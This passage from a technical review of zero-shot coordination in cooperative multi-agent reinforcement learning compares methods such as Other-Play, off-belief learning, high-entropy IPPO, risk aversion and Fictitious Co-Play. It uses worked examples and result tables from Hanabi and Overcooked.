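The IPPO result is the closest we have to a MAPPO score. IPPO agents average about 24 points when playing with themselves in the two-player game, and the IPPO agent scored less than half that here. In the three-player game, at least half of its games scored zero. Dizdarević and colleagues trained only one IPPO agent, so another run might have done better or worse. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, played only 100 games.

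More human data would probably help. An agent whose training partner was made from the full set of recordings scored 22.59 with two players and 18.80 with three. Imitating people and cooperating with them were also different skills. The clone itself predicted human moves better than any other tested agent, but was the worst partner. The agent that trained with a clone was a good partner in the two-player game, but predicted human moves very poorly.

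### Can a clone stand in for a person?

Dizdarević and colleagues compared their proxies with recordings of human play. The two-player proxies' most likely action matched the human player's in 63% of unseen positions, slightly less often than the original clones' did. The proxies also gave hints about as often as people did and had roughly as much information about the cards they played. The researchers have not yet tested the proxies in games with people, which they call the ultimate validation.

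Average measures like these can miss rare conventions. Fukushima and Puphal found that clones of human Hanabi players kept the conventions that people share with off-belief agents but lost those specific to people, such as hinting at one card to get a partner to play another. In the games released for the challenge, only about 2% of plays followed a hint at a different card, so a proxy could lose this convention and still predict most moves correctly. The challenge's proxies may have kept more of these conventions than Fukushima and Puphal's clones did, because they learned from far more games.

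The recordings also over-represent successful games and experienced players. Bard and colleagues noticed that online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is no longer possible. The released two-player games average 23.37 points and include none below 13. All the recorded players use techniques from one published system of conventions, so the proxies are much more representative of that community than of beginners. Carroll and colleagues' clones have a similar bias, because the researchers discarded very low-scoring games.

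Clones are also poor substitutes for people who learn. Carroll's clones had no memory, so they could not adapt. The Hanabi proxies do have memory, and Dizdarević and colleagues argue that they take a partner's unfamiliar convention into account. But their training rarely required this, because the people in the recordings played with others who knew the same system, and each proxy then practised with itself. Real participants improve quickly. In the 2021 Hanabi experiment, scores rose by about five points from the first set of three games to the second.

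The proxies may still rank agents correctly. Other-Play beat ordinary self-play by about 6.6 points with Hu's participants and by 3.8 with the two-player proxies, although the self-play agents in the two comparisons used different algorithms. Off-belief agents scored highest with the two-player proxies and also received some of the best ratings from people. This agreement covers only a few agents, and the proxies can't measure whether a person would want to play with any of them again.

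## Can a different training objective make separately trained agents compatible?

Ordinary self-play rewards any convention that the training partner shares. Several methods keep a single training run but change its objective so that a convention earns less reward if a separately trained partner is unlikely to share it. Other-Play scrambles the labels that partners could agree on. Off-belief learning changes what an agent infers from past moves. A large entropy bonus keeps both partners random during training, and strategic risk aversion replaces the partner with a slightly adversarial one.

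### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues start from the symmetries of a task, which are relabellings of its states, actions and observations that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Other-Play applies a random symmetry $\phi$ from the set of known symmetries $\Phi$ to the partner's policy, and maximises the average return:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\,J\big(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)\big).$$

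The program draws a separate relabelling for each agent at the start of every episode. Each agent observes and acts in its own relabelled version of the task. The rest of training can stay the same, so a researcher can add Other-Play to PPO or Q-learning.

In the 3×3 game from an earlier section, matching on action 1 or action 2 pays 2, mismatching them costs 2, and action 3 always pays 1. Other-Play exchanges the partner's labels 1 and 2 half the time, so the partner plays those actions equally often, whatever its policy prefers. If both players choose action 3 with probability $r$, actions 1 and 2 are therefore each worth $r$, and the objective becomes

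$$J_{\text{OP}}=(1-r)\,r+r=1-(1-r)^2.$$

This is highest at $r=1$, where both players always choose the safe action. Unlike in self-play, any drift away from it lowers the score.

Compatibility lowers the score by one point here, because the best self-play pair scores 2. The loss is smaller in Hu and colleagues' game with ten levers, where two players score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine and score 1 together, but two separately trained agents that each chose one of the nine at random would average 0.11. Other-Play agents choose the tenth lever and score 0.9 with one another, whether or not they trained together. In Gessler and colleagues' OvercookedV2 experiments, the loss averaged about 16% of the self-play score.

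Suppose the kitchen task stays the same if onions and tomatoes are swapped. If cook 1's labels are swapped and cook 2's are not, cook 1 puts out a plate to signal "onion" when the sign really shows tomato. The plate convention then fails in half of all episodes. Cook 1 does better to put the required ingredient itself on the counter, because that signal keeps its meaning under any relabelling.

Two cooks could also adopt the opposite convention, that the ingredient on the counter is the one *not* to use, and exchanging the labels would not change this convention either. Other-Play gives both conventions the same score, so two runs could still produce incompatible agents. Forkel and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a task can have several incompatible Other-Play solutions even when the designer knows every symmetry.

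The designer often doesn't know all the symmetries. Forkel and colleagues note that an existing method for learning them finds only approximate ones and may miss some. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* contains a likely example of missing symmetries, in the simple Demo Cook layout of OvercookedV2. Gessler and colleagues had relabelled only the ingredients in that layout and measured a cross-play score of 47. With the same relabelling, but with each cook's view centred on itself instead of fixed to the kitchen map, the score was 116.8. The fixed view apparently let agents form conventions about positions, which relabelling the ingredients could not disrupt.

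### Other-Play across implementations

Other-Play is meant for designers who work separately but agree on a learning rule. Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too. Their proof doesn't cover partners whose designers chose a different rule, although their Other-Play agent scored higher with people than a self-play agent did.

Designers who agree on the rule would still write different code. In August 2026, Wolski and colleagues tested whether those differences matter, using Other-Play with IPPO in Yokai, a cooperative game in which players peek at face-down cards and try to group them by colour. They began with three kinds of network and two entropy coefficients, 0.01 and 0.05, then varied details that programmers often choose differently, such as the discount factor, initial weights, number of hidden layers, learning-rate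 schedule and clipping of the critic's updates. They trained each of the resulting 22 implementations with 8 seeds, producing 176 policies.

Wolski and colleagues kept the 11 implementations that averaged at least 5 points in self-play, all of which had recurrent layers. Agents from the same implementation but different seeds averaged 4.89 points together (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17). Agents from different implementations averaged 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94). Changing the implementation as well as the seed therefore barely lowered the score.

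This supports the usual practice of testing only across seeds, but the test was mild. One team wrote all the variants and did not vary the choice of symmetries, on which separate designers could easily disagree. A real designer also might not know that a partner's implementation was one of the weak ones. Wolski and colleagues caution that they tested only one game, one base algorithm and one method for zero-shot coordination.

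### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning does not need a list of symmetries. It changes what an agent believes about the past. An agent normally interprets its partner's earlier moves according to how the partner really plays, which is how a plate comes to mean onion. In off-belief learning, the agent interprets them as if a fixed base policy $\pi_0$ had made them, but assumes that everyone will follow the new policy $\pi_1$ from now on. The value of action $a$ after an agent's own history $\tau^i$ is

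$$Q_1(a\mid\tau^i)=\sum_{\tau}P_{\pi_0}(\tau\mid\tau^i)\,G_{\pi_1}(\tau,a).$$

Here $\tau$ is a full history, including everything hidden from the agent. $P_{\pi_0}$ is the probability of that history if $\pi_0$ had chosen all the past actions, and $G_{\pi_1}$ is the expected return if all the players follow $\pi_1$ after action $a$. A separate network, the belief model, learns to estimate the hidden part of $\tau$.

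In the earlier plate example, an ordinary cook 2 that sees a plate acts as if the soup is onion with probability 0.82. If $\pi_0$ chooses actions at random, a plate is equally likely with either soup, so the probability stays at 0.5. Cook 2 then has no reason to react to plates, and cook 1 therefore has no reason to put them out. But if the kitchen has a button that displays the recipe, cook 2 still learns which soup it is when the button is pressed, because the rules of the game determine what the display means.

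This first level, with a random base policy, uses only literal information. The second level takes the first level's policy as its base, the third takes the second's, and so on. In Hanabi, suppose a card is playable with probability 0.3, and players at the first level hint at 60% of playable cards and 20% of unplayable ones, because telling a partner about playable cards is often useful. A player at the second level then infers that a hinted card is playable with probability

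$$\frac{0.6\times0.3}{0.6\times0.3+0.2\times0.7}\approx0.56.$$

When a partner acts on this inference, hinting at playable cards becomes more useful, so agents at the next level can infer even more from a hint. Conventions develop step by step from the same starting point in every run, so separate runs are likely to end up with the same ones.

In Hanabi, off-belief learning lowers self-play scores only slightly. Forkel and colleagues built a version based on IPPO and trained it to level 6 for two players. Its agents averaged 24.35 points in self-play and 24.30 in cross-play, while IPPO with a small entropy bonus scored 24.51 in self-play. With three players, level 4 agents scored 24.48 in self-play and 24.47 in cross-play. But off-belief learning takes much more computing time. The first level took 10 billion steps and each later level 5 billion, so one two-player run needed 35 billion steps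 and more than 240 hours on one graphics card, compared with more than 40 hours for an IPPO run.

The designers must also agree on the base policy and the number of levels. But the benefit seems to extend to quite different partners, because off-belief agents did well with the two-player human proxies and in people's ratings.

### Why enough entropy leaves one solution

In November 2025, Forkel and colleagues proposed a much simpler change, which is to raise PPO's entropy coefficient far above its usual value. They revised the paper in 2026. It proves a theorem for tabular policies, which store a separate number $\theta(a\mid\tau)$ for every action $a$ after every possible history $\tau$. A softmax turns these numbers into probabilities:

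$$\pi(a\mid\tau)=\frac{e^{\theta(a\mid\tau)}}{\sum_b e^{\theta(b\mid\tau)}}.$$

By the theorem, every Dec-POMDP has a finite threshold for the entropy coefficient $\sigma$, above which exact gradient training reaches the same joint policy from any starting weights. That policy treats interchangeable options alike. Agents from separate runs would therefore be identical, so their cross-play scores would equal their self-play scores.

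To see why, consider where training comes to rest. The reward raises the probability of valuable actions while the entropy bonus evens the probabilities out, and the two balance when

$$\pi(a\mid\tau)\propto e^{Q(a\mid\tau)/\sigma},$$

where $Q(a\mid\tau)$ is the action's average return with the current partner. With a large $\sigma$, even a considerable difference in value produces only a small difference in probability.

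In the 3×3 game, suppose both players choose action 1 slightly more often than action 2, by a difference of $d$, and let $s$ be the combined probability of the two actions. Action 1 is then worth $4d$ more than action 2. By the balance formula, this advantage produces a difference in probability of about $2sd/\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is less than $2s$, the new difference is larger than the old one, so a chance preference grows until the players have a convention. If $\sigma$ is greater than $2s$, the preference shrinks to nothing. Solving for $s$ gives a threshold of about $\sigma = 1.10$. This agrees with Forkel and colleagues' experiments, in which agents stopped breaking the symmetry between 1.0 and 1.2.

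The general proof starts with an extremely large coefficient, so reward hardly matters and training can converge only to a policy that makes every choice uniformly at random. As the coefficient decreases, this solution changes gradually, and at first no second solution appears. Relabelling a solution also gives a solution, so while there is only one, relabelling must leave it unchanged, which means the policy is symmetric.

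The theorem leaves exactly one policy above the threshold. Other-Play guarantees less, because it rules out conventions that break a known symmetry but can leave several symmetric policies to choose from.

However, the theorem does not cover the networks that researchers train. A table for Hanabi would be impossibly large, and a neural network shares weights between situations. The theorem also assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Forkel and colleagues claimed in an earlier version of the paper that training with noisy gradients and ordinary steps would almost surely converge to the same policy, but they found a mistake in that part of the proof and now offer the claim only as a conjecture.

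The kind of entropy bonus matters too. PPO's bonus rewards randomness only at the current step, while some other algorithms also reward actions that lead to situations where the agent can be random later. Suppose players who score 2 in the 3×3 game go on to another round with ten meaningless actions. An algorithm that rewards future entropy would encourage them to reach that round, so a larger entropy coefficient would give them more reason to break the symmetry.

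### Choosing the most probable action after training

A policy trained with a large entropy bonus plays badly if it keeps acting at random. With $\sigma=1.2$ in the 3×3 game, the balance formula gives a 44% chance that a player chooses the safe action and a 28% chance for each other action, for an average score of about 0.69. Forkel and colleagues therefore switch off the randomness after training, so the agent always takes its most probable action. In this game, that is the safe action, and the score rises to 1.

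This works when the best action with a random partner is also the best action with a partner that no longer makes random mistakes, which isn't always the case. In Forkel and colleagues' version of the light-signalling game, showing Bob the animal costs Alice 3 points, a guess gains or loses 10, and either player can bail out for 1 point. With $\sigma=8.1$, according to the balance formula, a Bob who has seen the animal still guesses wrong about 6% of the time and bails out 23% of the time. Showing him the animal therefore earns an average of 6.7 points, or 3.7 after the cost, which is better than bailing out. The trained agents learned to show the animal at this setting, and they scored the full 7 once they stopped acting at random.

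If Alice loses 8 points for showing the animal, the same calculation gives her an expected score of −1.3, so she bails out for 1 point. Showing it would earn 2 points with a reliable Bob, but she never trains with one. In the experiment, every coefficient high enough to prevent incompatible conventions also made Alice bail out. Off-belief learning should avoid this problem because it evaluates Alice's action on the assumption that Bob will follow the new policy, and it doesn't need to keep that policy random.

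In another example from Forkel and colleagues, two players each choose one of three actions. They receive a reward of 3, 3 or 2, depending on the action, if their choices match, and nothing if they don't. A large entropy bonus makes the first two actions equally likely and the third less likely. If each player then chooses between the tied actions at random, they average 1.5, although they could always get 2 by choosing the third. The method prevents the players from favouring one of the tied actions, but it doesn't lead them to the third action, which they could both find.

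### Results in Hanabi and Overcooked

Forkel and colleagues trained IPPO agents with recurrent networks in Hanabi, using four seeds for each setting with two to four players and five seeds with five players. The lower entropy coefficient was 0.01, and the higher was 0.05 (0.08 with five players). They repeated the training at the higher coefficient with a network that processes public and private information separately. Each cell gives the self-play score, then the cross-play score, for agents that always take their most probable action.

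| Players | Lower entropy | Higher entropy | Higher entropy, separate processing |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 24.51 / 15.45 | 24.48 / 24.45 | 24.49 / 24.46 |
| 3 | 24.76 / 3.57 | 24.48 / 24.28 | 24.66 / 24.55 |
| 4 | 24.59 / 0.31 | 24.34 / 24.10 | 24.55 / 24.30 |
| 5 | 24.09 / 0.32 | 23.32 / 21.27 | 23.73 / 23.59 |

With two players, the higher coefficient lowered the self-play score by 0.03 points and raised the cross-play score by 9. With four players, it turned almost complete failure into near-perfect play. The two-player cross-play scores are also slightly higher than the 24.30 scored by the best off-belief agents, which need a belief model and several rounds of training. Forkel and colleagues had picked a coefficient of 0.05 because it did best in an earlier sweep, so they trained new agents for this comparison to avoid benefiting from a lucky set of seeds.

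The two-player score for lower entropy is uncertain, because another set of four runs in the same paper, apparently with the same settings, averaged 22.78 in cross-play. The gain from higher entropy with two players might be anywhere from 2 to 9 points. With more players, the gain is too large for this variation between runs to explain.

Too much entropy can lower scores. When the agents' advantage estimates relied entirely on observed rewards ($\lambda=1$), an entropy coefficient of 0.05 produced agents that were perfectly compatible but played much worse, scoring 14.96 in both self-play and cross-play. The network also matters, since feed-forward agents needed much higher coefficients than recurrent ones before separate runs became compatible. Forkel and colleagues suggest that agents that remember only their last observation need very specialised conventions to communicate.

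In Overcooked, Forkel and colleagues used 48 seeds per coefficient on four of the standard layouts and 16 on Cramped Room. Self-play and cross-play scores converged as the coefficient rose. When agents took their most probable action, cross-play scores sometimes kept improving up to a coefficient of 0.50, and self-play scores sometimes improved too. The earlier Overcooked research they cite used coefficients of at most 0.1, and sometimes only 0.005, so its IPPO baselines may have been needlessly incompatible.

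The improvement in Overcooked may come mainly from more varied training rather than from the theorem. A cook that often moves at random sees more of the situations a stranger might create, and Gessler and colleagues found that this kind of variety removes much of the loss. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

Agents trained with different coefficients were almost perfectly compatible in Hanabi if both coefficients were high and close together, which is still a narrow range of partners. Rainbow agents from separate runs were also compatible with each other but failed with rule-based players. Forkel and colleagues did not test their agents with people or human proxies, so it is unclear whether high-entropy IPPO would do much better with them than ordinary IPPO.

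### Tasks where high entropy is not enough

The clearest failure in Forkel and colleagues' own experiments was in Yokai. The gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the entropy coefficient was so high that the agents could no longer learn to play well, and they lost most of the self-play score they could otherwise achieve. Other settings might do better, but as in the game where signaling reduces the reward, good play in Yokai may depend on partners being more reliable than a high-entropy policy allows.

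*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, which appeared in October 2026, reports more failures. In its Card Alignment Game, two agents each pick one of five cards and score 1 if they choose the same one. IPPO agents always matched in self-play, but in cross-play they matched only at the chance rate of 20%. Raising the entropy coefficient as high as 100,000 didn't help. Other-Play agents matched at the chance rate even in self-play.

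The result is weaker evidence against these methods than it seems. The agents can point at cards for seven steps before they choose, but neither can see where the other points. Nothing that happens in an episode singles out one card, so without more information, agents that treat all the cards alike cannot do better than 20%.

The same paper adds a channel between the agents with a method called MATE (mutual attention for zero-shot teaming), which builds on Other-Play and IPPO. Each agent's network produces a map of how strongly it is using each part of its view, and the partner receives this attention map at the next step. An extra training loss pulls each agent's attention towards the objects that its partner will attend to next, so two agents can use each other's maps to settle on a card. Their average scores were 0.87 in self-play and 0.82 in cross-play. Without the partner's map, the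 scores fell to chance. With the map but without Other-Play, agents matched every time in self-play but only at the chance rate in cross-play, so Other-Play's relabelling was still necessary.

In a foraging task, two agents had 50 steps to collect eight apples, and each apple took both agents to collect. IPPO scored 0.36 in self-play and 0.23 in cross-play. High entropy raised both scores and nearly closed the gap between them. Other-Play narrowed the gap but lowered the self-play score. MATE did best, scoring 0.46 in self-play and 0.45 in cross-play.

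The comparison in the simple Demo Cook layout is closer. The table gives cross-play scores and standard errors over 12 seeds. The high-entropy IPPO result is for the coefficient with the best cross-play score.

| Method | Cross-play score |
|---|---:|
| IPPO | 104.2 ± 17.8 |
| Other-Play | 116.8 ± 10.9 |
| High-entropy IPPO | 125.3 ± 14.4 |
| MATE | 132.2 ± 3.0 |

MATE's lead of 7 points over high-entropy IPPO is well within the margin of error. MATE also scored lower in self-play than ordinary IPPO, 143.3 compared with 167.6. Another entropy coefficient gave 208.6 in self-play but only 120.6 in cross-play, so high entropy did not remove the incompatibility here either.

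MATE's partners must be able to send and read attention maps, so the method can't be used without changes with a person or an agent of a different design. The method also needs a program that identifies the important objects during training.

### Strategic risk aversion

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, prepare each agent for a partner that plays worse than the real one. Agent $i$ maximises

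$$U_i^{\kappa}(\pi^i,\pi^{-i})=\min_{\tilde\pi}\Big[U_i(\pi^i,\tilde\pi)+\frac1\kappa D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tilde\pi\,\|\,\pi^{-i}\big)\Big]$$

plus an entropy bonus. $U_i$ is the agent's ordinary expected return, $\pi^{-i}$ is the real partner's policy, and $\tilde\pi$ is the policy of an imaginary adversary who takes the partner's place. The adversary tries to lower the agent's return, but the second term makes it costly to depart from the partner's real behaviour. With $\kappa$ close to 0, the adversary copies the partner. A larger $\kappa$ gives it more freedom.

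In the 3×3 game, suppose the partner plays action 1 with probability 0.9 and action 2 with probability 0.1. Action 1 is then worth 1.6 on average, more than the safe action's 1. With $\kappa=1$, the adversary's best choice is to play action 2 about 86% of the time. Action 1 is then worth only 0.15, including the penalty term, so the safe action is better.

But if the partner always plays action 1, the penalty for any other action is infinite, so the adversary has to play action 1 as well and the convention remains. Risk aversion therefore depends on the partner keeping some randomness, which the entropy bonus provides.

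Qu and colleagues train each agent with its own adversary network. The agent collects episodes with the adversary in place of its partner and updates its policy with IPPO's usual objective. The adversary learns to lower the agent's return while keeping its policy close to the partner's.

The method mainly targets free-riding, in which one agent does the work and the other shares the reward. Qu and colleagues study games where each agent also pays a private cost for its effort, so these are not strictly Dec-POMDPs. In one example, both players receive 1 point if at least one of them works, and working costs 0.4. Without risk aversion, the game has one symmetric equilibrium and two in which one player works much more than the other. A free-rider depends completely on its partner's effort, so an adversary can hurt it badly by working less. Once $\kappa$ is large enough, the two unequal equilibria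 disappear.

Qu and colleagues prove that in two-player symmetric games of this kind, no equilibrium has a difference in effort costs greater than $\delta$ if $\kappa$ exceeds $C/\delta^2$, where $C$ depends on the game and the entropy bonus. In another class of games, they prove that more risk aversion raises the shared reward, although the agents' private costs can eventually outweigh the gain.

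Free-riding also explains some low cross-play scores. If each training run produces one worker and one idler, a mixed team may contain two idlers. Qu and colleagues found this pattern in a small grid kitchen where agents lost 0.2 points for moving and 2 for colliding. They trained 30 runs with IPPO and 30 with risk aversion. In every IPPO run, one agent ended up avoiding movement, and the average IPPO score fell sharply in cross-play. The risk-averse agents shared the work and scored about as well with partners from other runs as with their training partners. They also scored higher than the IPPO agents in training.

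In Tag, a pursuit game with two chasers, risk-averse chasers scored slightly less than IPPO chasers with their training partners. With new partners, their score barely fell, while IPPO's dropped sharply. The risk-averse chasers also did better with IPPO-trained partners and against a runner they had not trained against, so the benefit was not limited to partners trained by the same method. Qu and colleagues varied IPPO's entropy coefficient in both the kitchen and Tag and found no value that made it reliable with new partners.

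The evidence from Hanabi is weaker. In a reduced version with three colours and three ranks, risk-averse agents lost less of their score in cross-play than IPPO agents did, but they still lost some. Both methods used an entropy coefficient of 0.001, a fiftieth of the value that worked for Forkel and colleagues in the full two-player game, so the comparison doesn't show that risk aversion beats well-tuned IPPO in Hanabi.

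Qu and colleagues also used PPO to train small language models together and then gave them new partners, in an experiment that the literature search mentioned earlier missed. Two models debated school mathematics problems for three rounds, and a problem counted as solved only if both ended with the right answer. The researchers tested all six pairings of four trained models of different sizes. Risk-averse models solved more problems in every pairing, averaging 73%, compared with 68% for IPPO. The largest improvement was from 71% to 85%, and the smallest was less than 2 percentage points.

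The trained models also debated a less familiar partner, a Llama model with no debate training. With this partner, the trained model's own accuracy was 2 to 8 percentage points higher with risk aversion than with IPPO, depending on the model. The results have no margins of error, and they don't show how much accuracy the IPPO models lost by changing partners. During training, the risk-averse models were slightly less accurate than the IPPO models at the end of their debates, because they were debating an adversary that was learning to mislead them.

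## Does training with varied partners produce agents that adapt?

Training with many partners can make an agent less dependent on any one of them. But the agent may learn one cautious routine that works acceptably with all of them instead of learning to tell them apart, so a better score with unfamiliar partners is not enough to show that it adapts.

What the agent learns depends partly on how long it plays with each partner. Suppose half the partners in training put out a plate to signal onion and half to signal tomato. The right soup earns 20 points and the wrong soup loses 20, but the agent can also serve a broth that always earns 15. Over $n$ soups, serving only broth earns $15n$. An agent that assumes one code and switches if the first soup is wrong earns $20n$ with half its partners and $20n-40$ with the others, for an average of $20n-20$. Adapting is better only if an episode has more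 than four soups. In shorter episodes, training with the same partners teaches the agent to serve broth.

### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP). They first trained 32 agents by self-play in a version of Overcooked, changing only the random seed. From each run they kept three copies of the network: one from before training, one from the point where it earned half its final reward, and one from the end. They then froze all 96 copies and trained a new agent with partners drawn at random from this pool:

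$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\frac{1}{96}\sum_{k=1}^{96}J(\pi,\pi_k).$$

Partners from different seeds have different conventions, and the early copies are clumsy. Because the partners never learn, the new agent has to do all the adjusting. It was trained with V-MPO, not PPO. Its network had a recurrent layer, so it could in principle keep an online estimate of its partner.

Strouse and colleagues tested the FCP agent with three groups of partners: a clone of human play, separate self-play agents that varied in network and amount of training, and untrained networks. With each group, FCP scored higher than self-play, a population of 32 agents that learned together, and an agent trained with a human clone. They also varied the pool of training partners. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per episode.

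| Test partner | Full FCP | No early copies | No early copies, varied networks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clone of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained networks | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Without the early copies, the agent delivered less than half as many soups with the human clone. The reduced pool still had 32 separately trained partners, so variety among fully trained partners was evidently not enough. The early copies may have taught the agent to help less skilled cooks. They may also have left the kitchen in unusual states, which would help for the same reason as the varied starting states Gessler and colleagues tried. The result with untrained networks is less surprising, because a third of FCP's training partners were also untrained.

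FCP also did well in 2021 with 114 human participants, who each played with agents from every method and said after every two games which of the last two partners they preferred. Teams with FCP scored significantly higher than those with other agents, and participants strongly preferred FCP. This suggested that researchers did not need human data, but the agent trained with a human clone may have been at a disadvantage. The researchers recorded only five games per layout and split them between the training clone and the test clone, whereas Carroll and colleagues had kept between 12 and 17.

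Later results have been more mixed. FCP did worse than an agent trained with a clone when each was paired with the two-player Hanabi proxies. In OvercookedV2, FCP agents did not learn to switch codes reliably.

### How to make partners differ

Self-play runs with different seeds can learn the same convention. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) built a matching game with four equally rewarding conventions. One convention included six of the ten possible actions, and two included only one action each. Most self-play runs found the largest convention. They then sorted the trained agents by convention and drew training partners from each convention equally often. An agent trained this way earned about 40% more with test partners who were spread evenly over the four conventions.

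Other methods change what the partners learn in the first place. Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP) gives a bonus when the partners' average policy spreads its probability over many actions. Adversarial diversity goes further by rewarding each new agent for doing well with its own partner and badly with the agents already in the pool. In a simple form, the $n$th agent maximises

$$J(\pi_n,\pi_n)-\alpha\max_{k<n}J(\pi_n,\pi_k),$$

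where $\alpha$ sets how strongly training discourages compatibility. In the 3×3 game from an earlier section, suppose the first agent always plays action 1 and $\alpha=1$. A second agent that also plays action 1 scores $2-2=0$, and one that plays the safe action scores $1-1=0$. An agent that plays action 2 scores $2-(-2)=4$, so training finds the opposite convention.

An objective that subtracts an agent's score with other agents from its score with itself can reward sabotage when a task has only one sensible way to play. Suppose ordinary cooks score 200 with each other and with every other agent, so a new ordinary cook has an objective of 0. Another cook starts each episode by turning around twice. If its partner does the same, they cook normally and score 195 because of the delay. If the partner doesn't, the cook blocks the pot until the episode ends and they score 0. Its objective is $195-0=195$,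 although it cooks the same way as everyone else. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* describes this kind of sabotage. An agent trained with such partners practises dealing with obstruction that no cooperative stranger would attempt.

That paper's own method, CoMeDi, tries to prevent sabotage with mixed play. Each episode opens with a mixture of self-play and cross-play moves, and then the new agent continues with its usual partner. The agent earns reward for cooperating from that point on, so an unfamiliar opening is no longer a reliable sign that it should stop cooperating.

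Even a varied pool of partners can lack important strategies. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) found that a CoMeDi population had learned no strategies involving tomatoes, and that agents trained with it cooperated poorly with people. The paper's method, GAMMA, trains a generative model on recorded games and samples new partners from it. GAMMA improved the results with people for CoMeDi, FCP and MEP populations, but the model trained on CoMeDi's games didn't learn to use tomatoes either.

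In Sriraman and colleagues' three tasks, agents trained with CoMeDi or the related method LIPO usually scored lower than FCP agents when paired with partners that followed one fixed convention. The FCP pools were at least twice as large, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of adversarial diversity.

### Variety without a population

Training a whole population before the main agent is expensive. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, report that MEP could take more than 15 hours for one Overcooked layout on a single graphics card, compared with less than an hour for self-play. Their method, E3T, makes the partner a mixture of the agent's current policy $\pi^e$ and a policy $\pi^r$ that moves at random:

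$$\pi^p=(1-\epsilon)\pi^e+\epsilon\pi^r.$$

Overcooked has six actions, so if $\epsilon=0.3$ and the agent would choose an action with probability 0.95, its partner chooses that action with probability $0.7\times0.95+0.3/6$, or about 0.72. The main agent trains with PPO. It also has a network that predicts the partner's next action from the partner's recent actions and the states in which it took them. The policy receives this prediction as an extra input.

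Yan and colleagues prove that training with the mixed partner can lower the agent's score with an ordinary copy of itself by at most $4\alpha\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\alpha$ is now the largest possible reward. With $\alpha=20$, $\epsilon=0.3$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this limit is 240,000 points. The highest possible discounted return is 2,000, so the limit is too loose to be useful at these settings.

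Random moves also add only limited variety. They expose the agent to mistakes and unusual situations, but not to a partner who consistently uses the opposite code. If a cook puts out a plate to signal onion but moves at random 30% of the time, a plate still signals onion more often than tomato.

Ranked policy memory (RPM) takes its extra partners from earlier in the same training run. It extends MAPPO by saving past policies, ranking them by the reward they were earning at the time, and letting some of them play in later episodes. Qiu, Ma and colleagues proposed it in 2022 for Melting Pot, a collection of games that tests agents with unfamiliar co-players, and reported higher scores than MAPPO alone. Because all the saved policies come from one run, they probably vary more in skill than in convention. Many Melting Pot games also involve conflicting interests, so a higher score there may reflect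 something other than better coordination.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, force partners to find other ways of doing the task. Their method, State-Blocked Coordination (SBC), picks a state $\tilde s$ that came up earlier in training and penalises a set of practice partners for getting close to it:

$$\tilde R=R-\frac{\alpha}{\lVert s_{t+1}-\tilde s\rVert+\varepsilon}.$$

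Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If the blocked state has a cook in the left-hand corridor, for example, the practice partners learn to go around the other way. Only the partners are given the blocked state. The main agent trains for the ordinary reward, half of the time with these partners and half with copies of itself. Both policies learn with IPPO.

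Blocking some states, such as the one where a cook picks up a plate, would make the task nearly impossible. SBC therefore estimates how much blocking each state lowers the return, $\Delta V$, and chooses states to block with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta\Delta V}$. $\beta$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. By the end, a state that lowers the return by 3 points when blocked is about 0.14 times as likely to be chosen as one that lowers it by 1 point.

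Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), which Jha, Carvalho and colleagues proposed in 2025, varies the task rather than the partner. An agent trains by ordinary self-play in many computer-generated kitchens. A habit such as always walking clockwise is of little use in a kitchen with no ring to walk around, so the agent has to learn more general ways of sharing the work.

Kang and colleagues compared these methods in the original Overcooked, with IPPO as the base algorithm and ten seeds for each. Each cell gives the self-play score, then the cross-play score with other runs of the same method.

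| Layout | IPPO | FCP | E3T | CEC | SBC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Counter Circuit | 158 / 32 | 103 / 107 | 121 / 38 | 82 / 52 | 246 / 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 / 41 | 159 / 166 | 181 / 98 | 203 / 175 | 333 / 316 |
| Cramped Room | 253 / 187 | 224 / 227 | 234 / 165 | 221 / 219 | 257 / 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 / 10 | 128 / 140 | 176 / 105 | 112 / 81 | 193 / 160 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 500 / 499 | 498 / 479 | 229 / 226 | 283 / 251 | 500 / 493 |

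CEC had higher cross-play scores than IPPO on four of the five layouts, so an agent can become more compatible with new partners without training with a population. CEC beat FCP only on Coordination Ring, but the comparison is uneven because CEC trained one network for all the layouts, using 3 billion steps, while FCP trained a separate agent for each layout with 30 million. Kang and colleagues also list only five environments for CEC, apparently based on the standard layouts, and a wider range might have worked better.

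Varying the kitchen layout should do most to reduce habits that depend on the layout. It gives agents no obvious reason to abandon an arbitrary code, because two copies of one network could use a plate to mean "onion" in every kitchen. The original Overcooked can't test this because its cooks have little need for codes.

SBC had the best cross-play score on four layouts and was almost level with IPPO on the fifth. But Kang and colleagues chose its two main settings separately for each layout, based on cross-play experiments, which gave SBC an advantage. Their baselines also seem weak. IPPO scored 10 in cross-play on Forced Coordination, where Gessler and colleagues' ordinary PPO agents scored 138. FCP's pool contained copies saved one third of the way through training, two thirds of the way through and at the end, but no untrained networks, even though early copies had made a large difference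 in the original FCP experiment.

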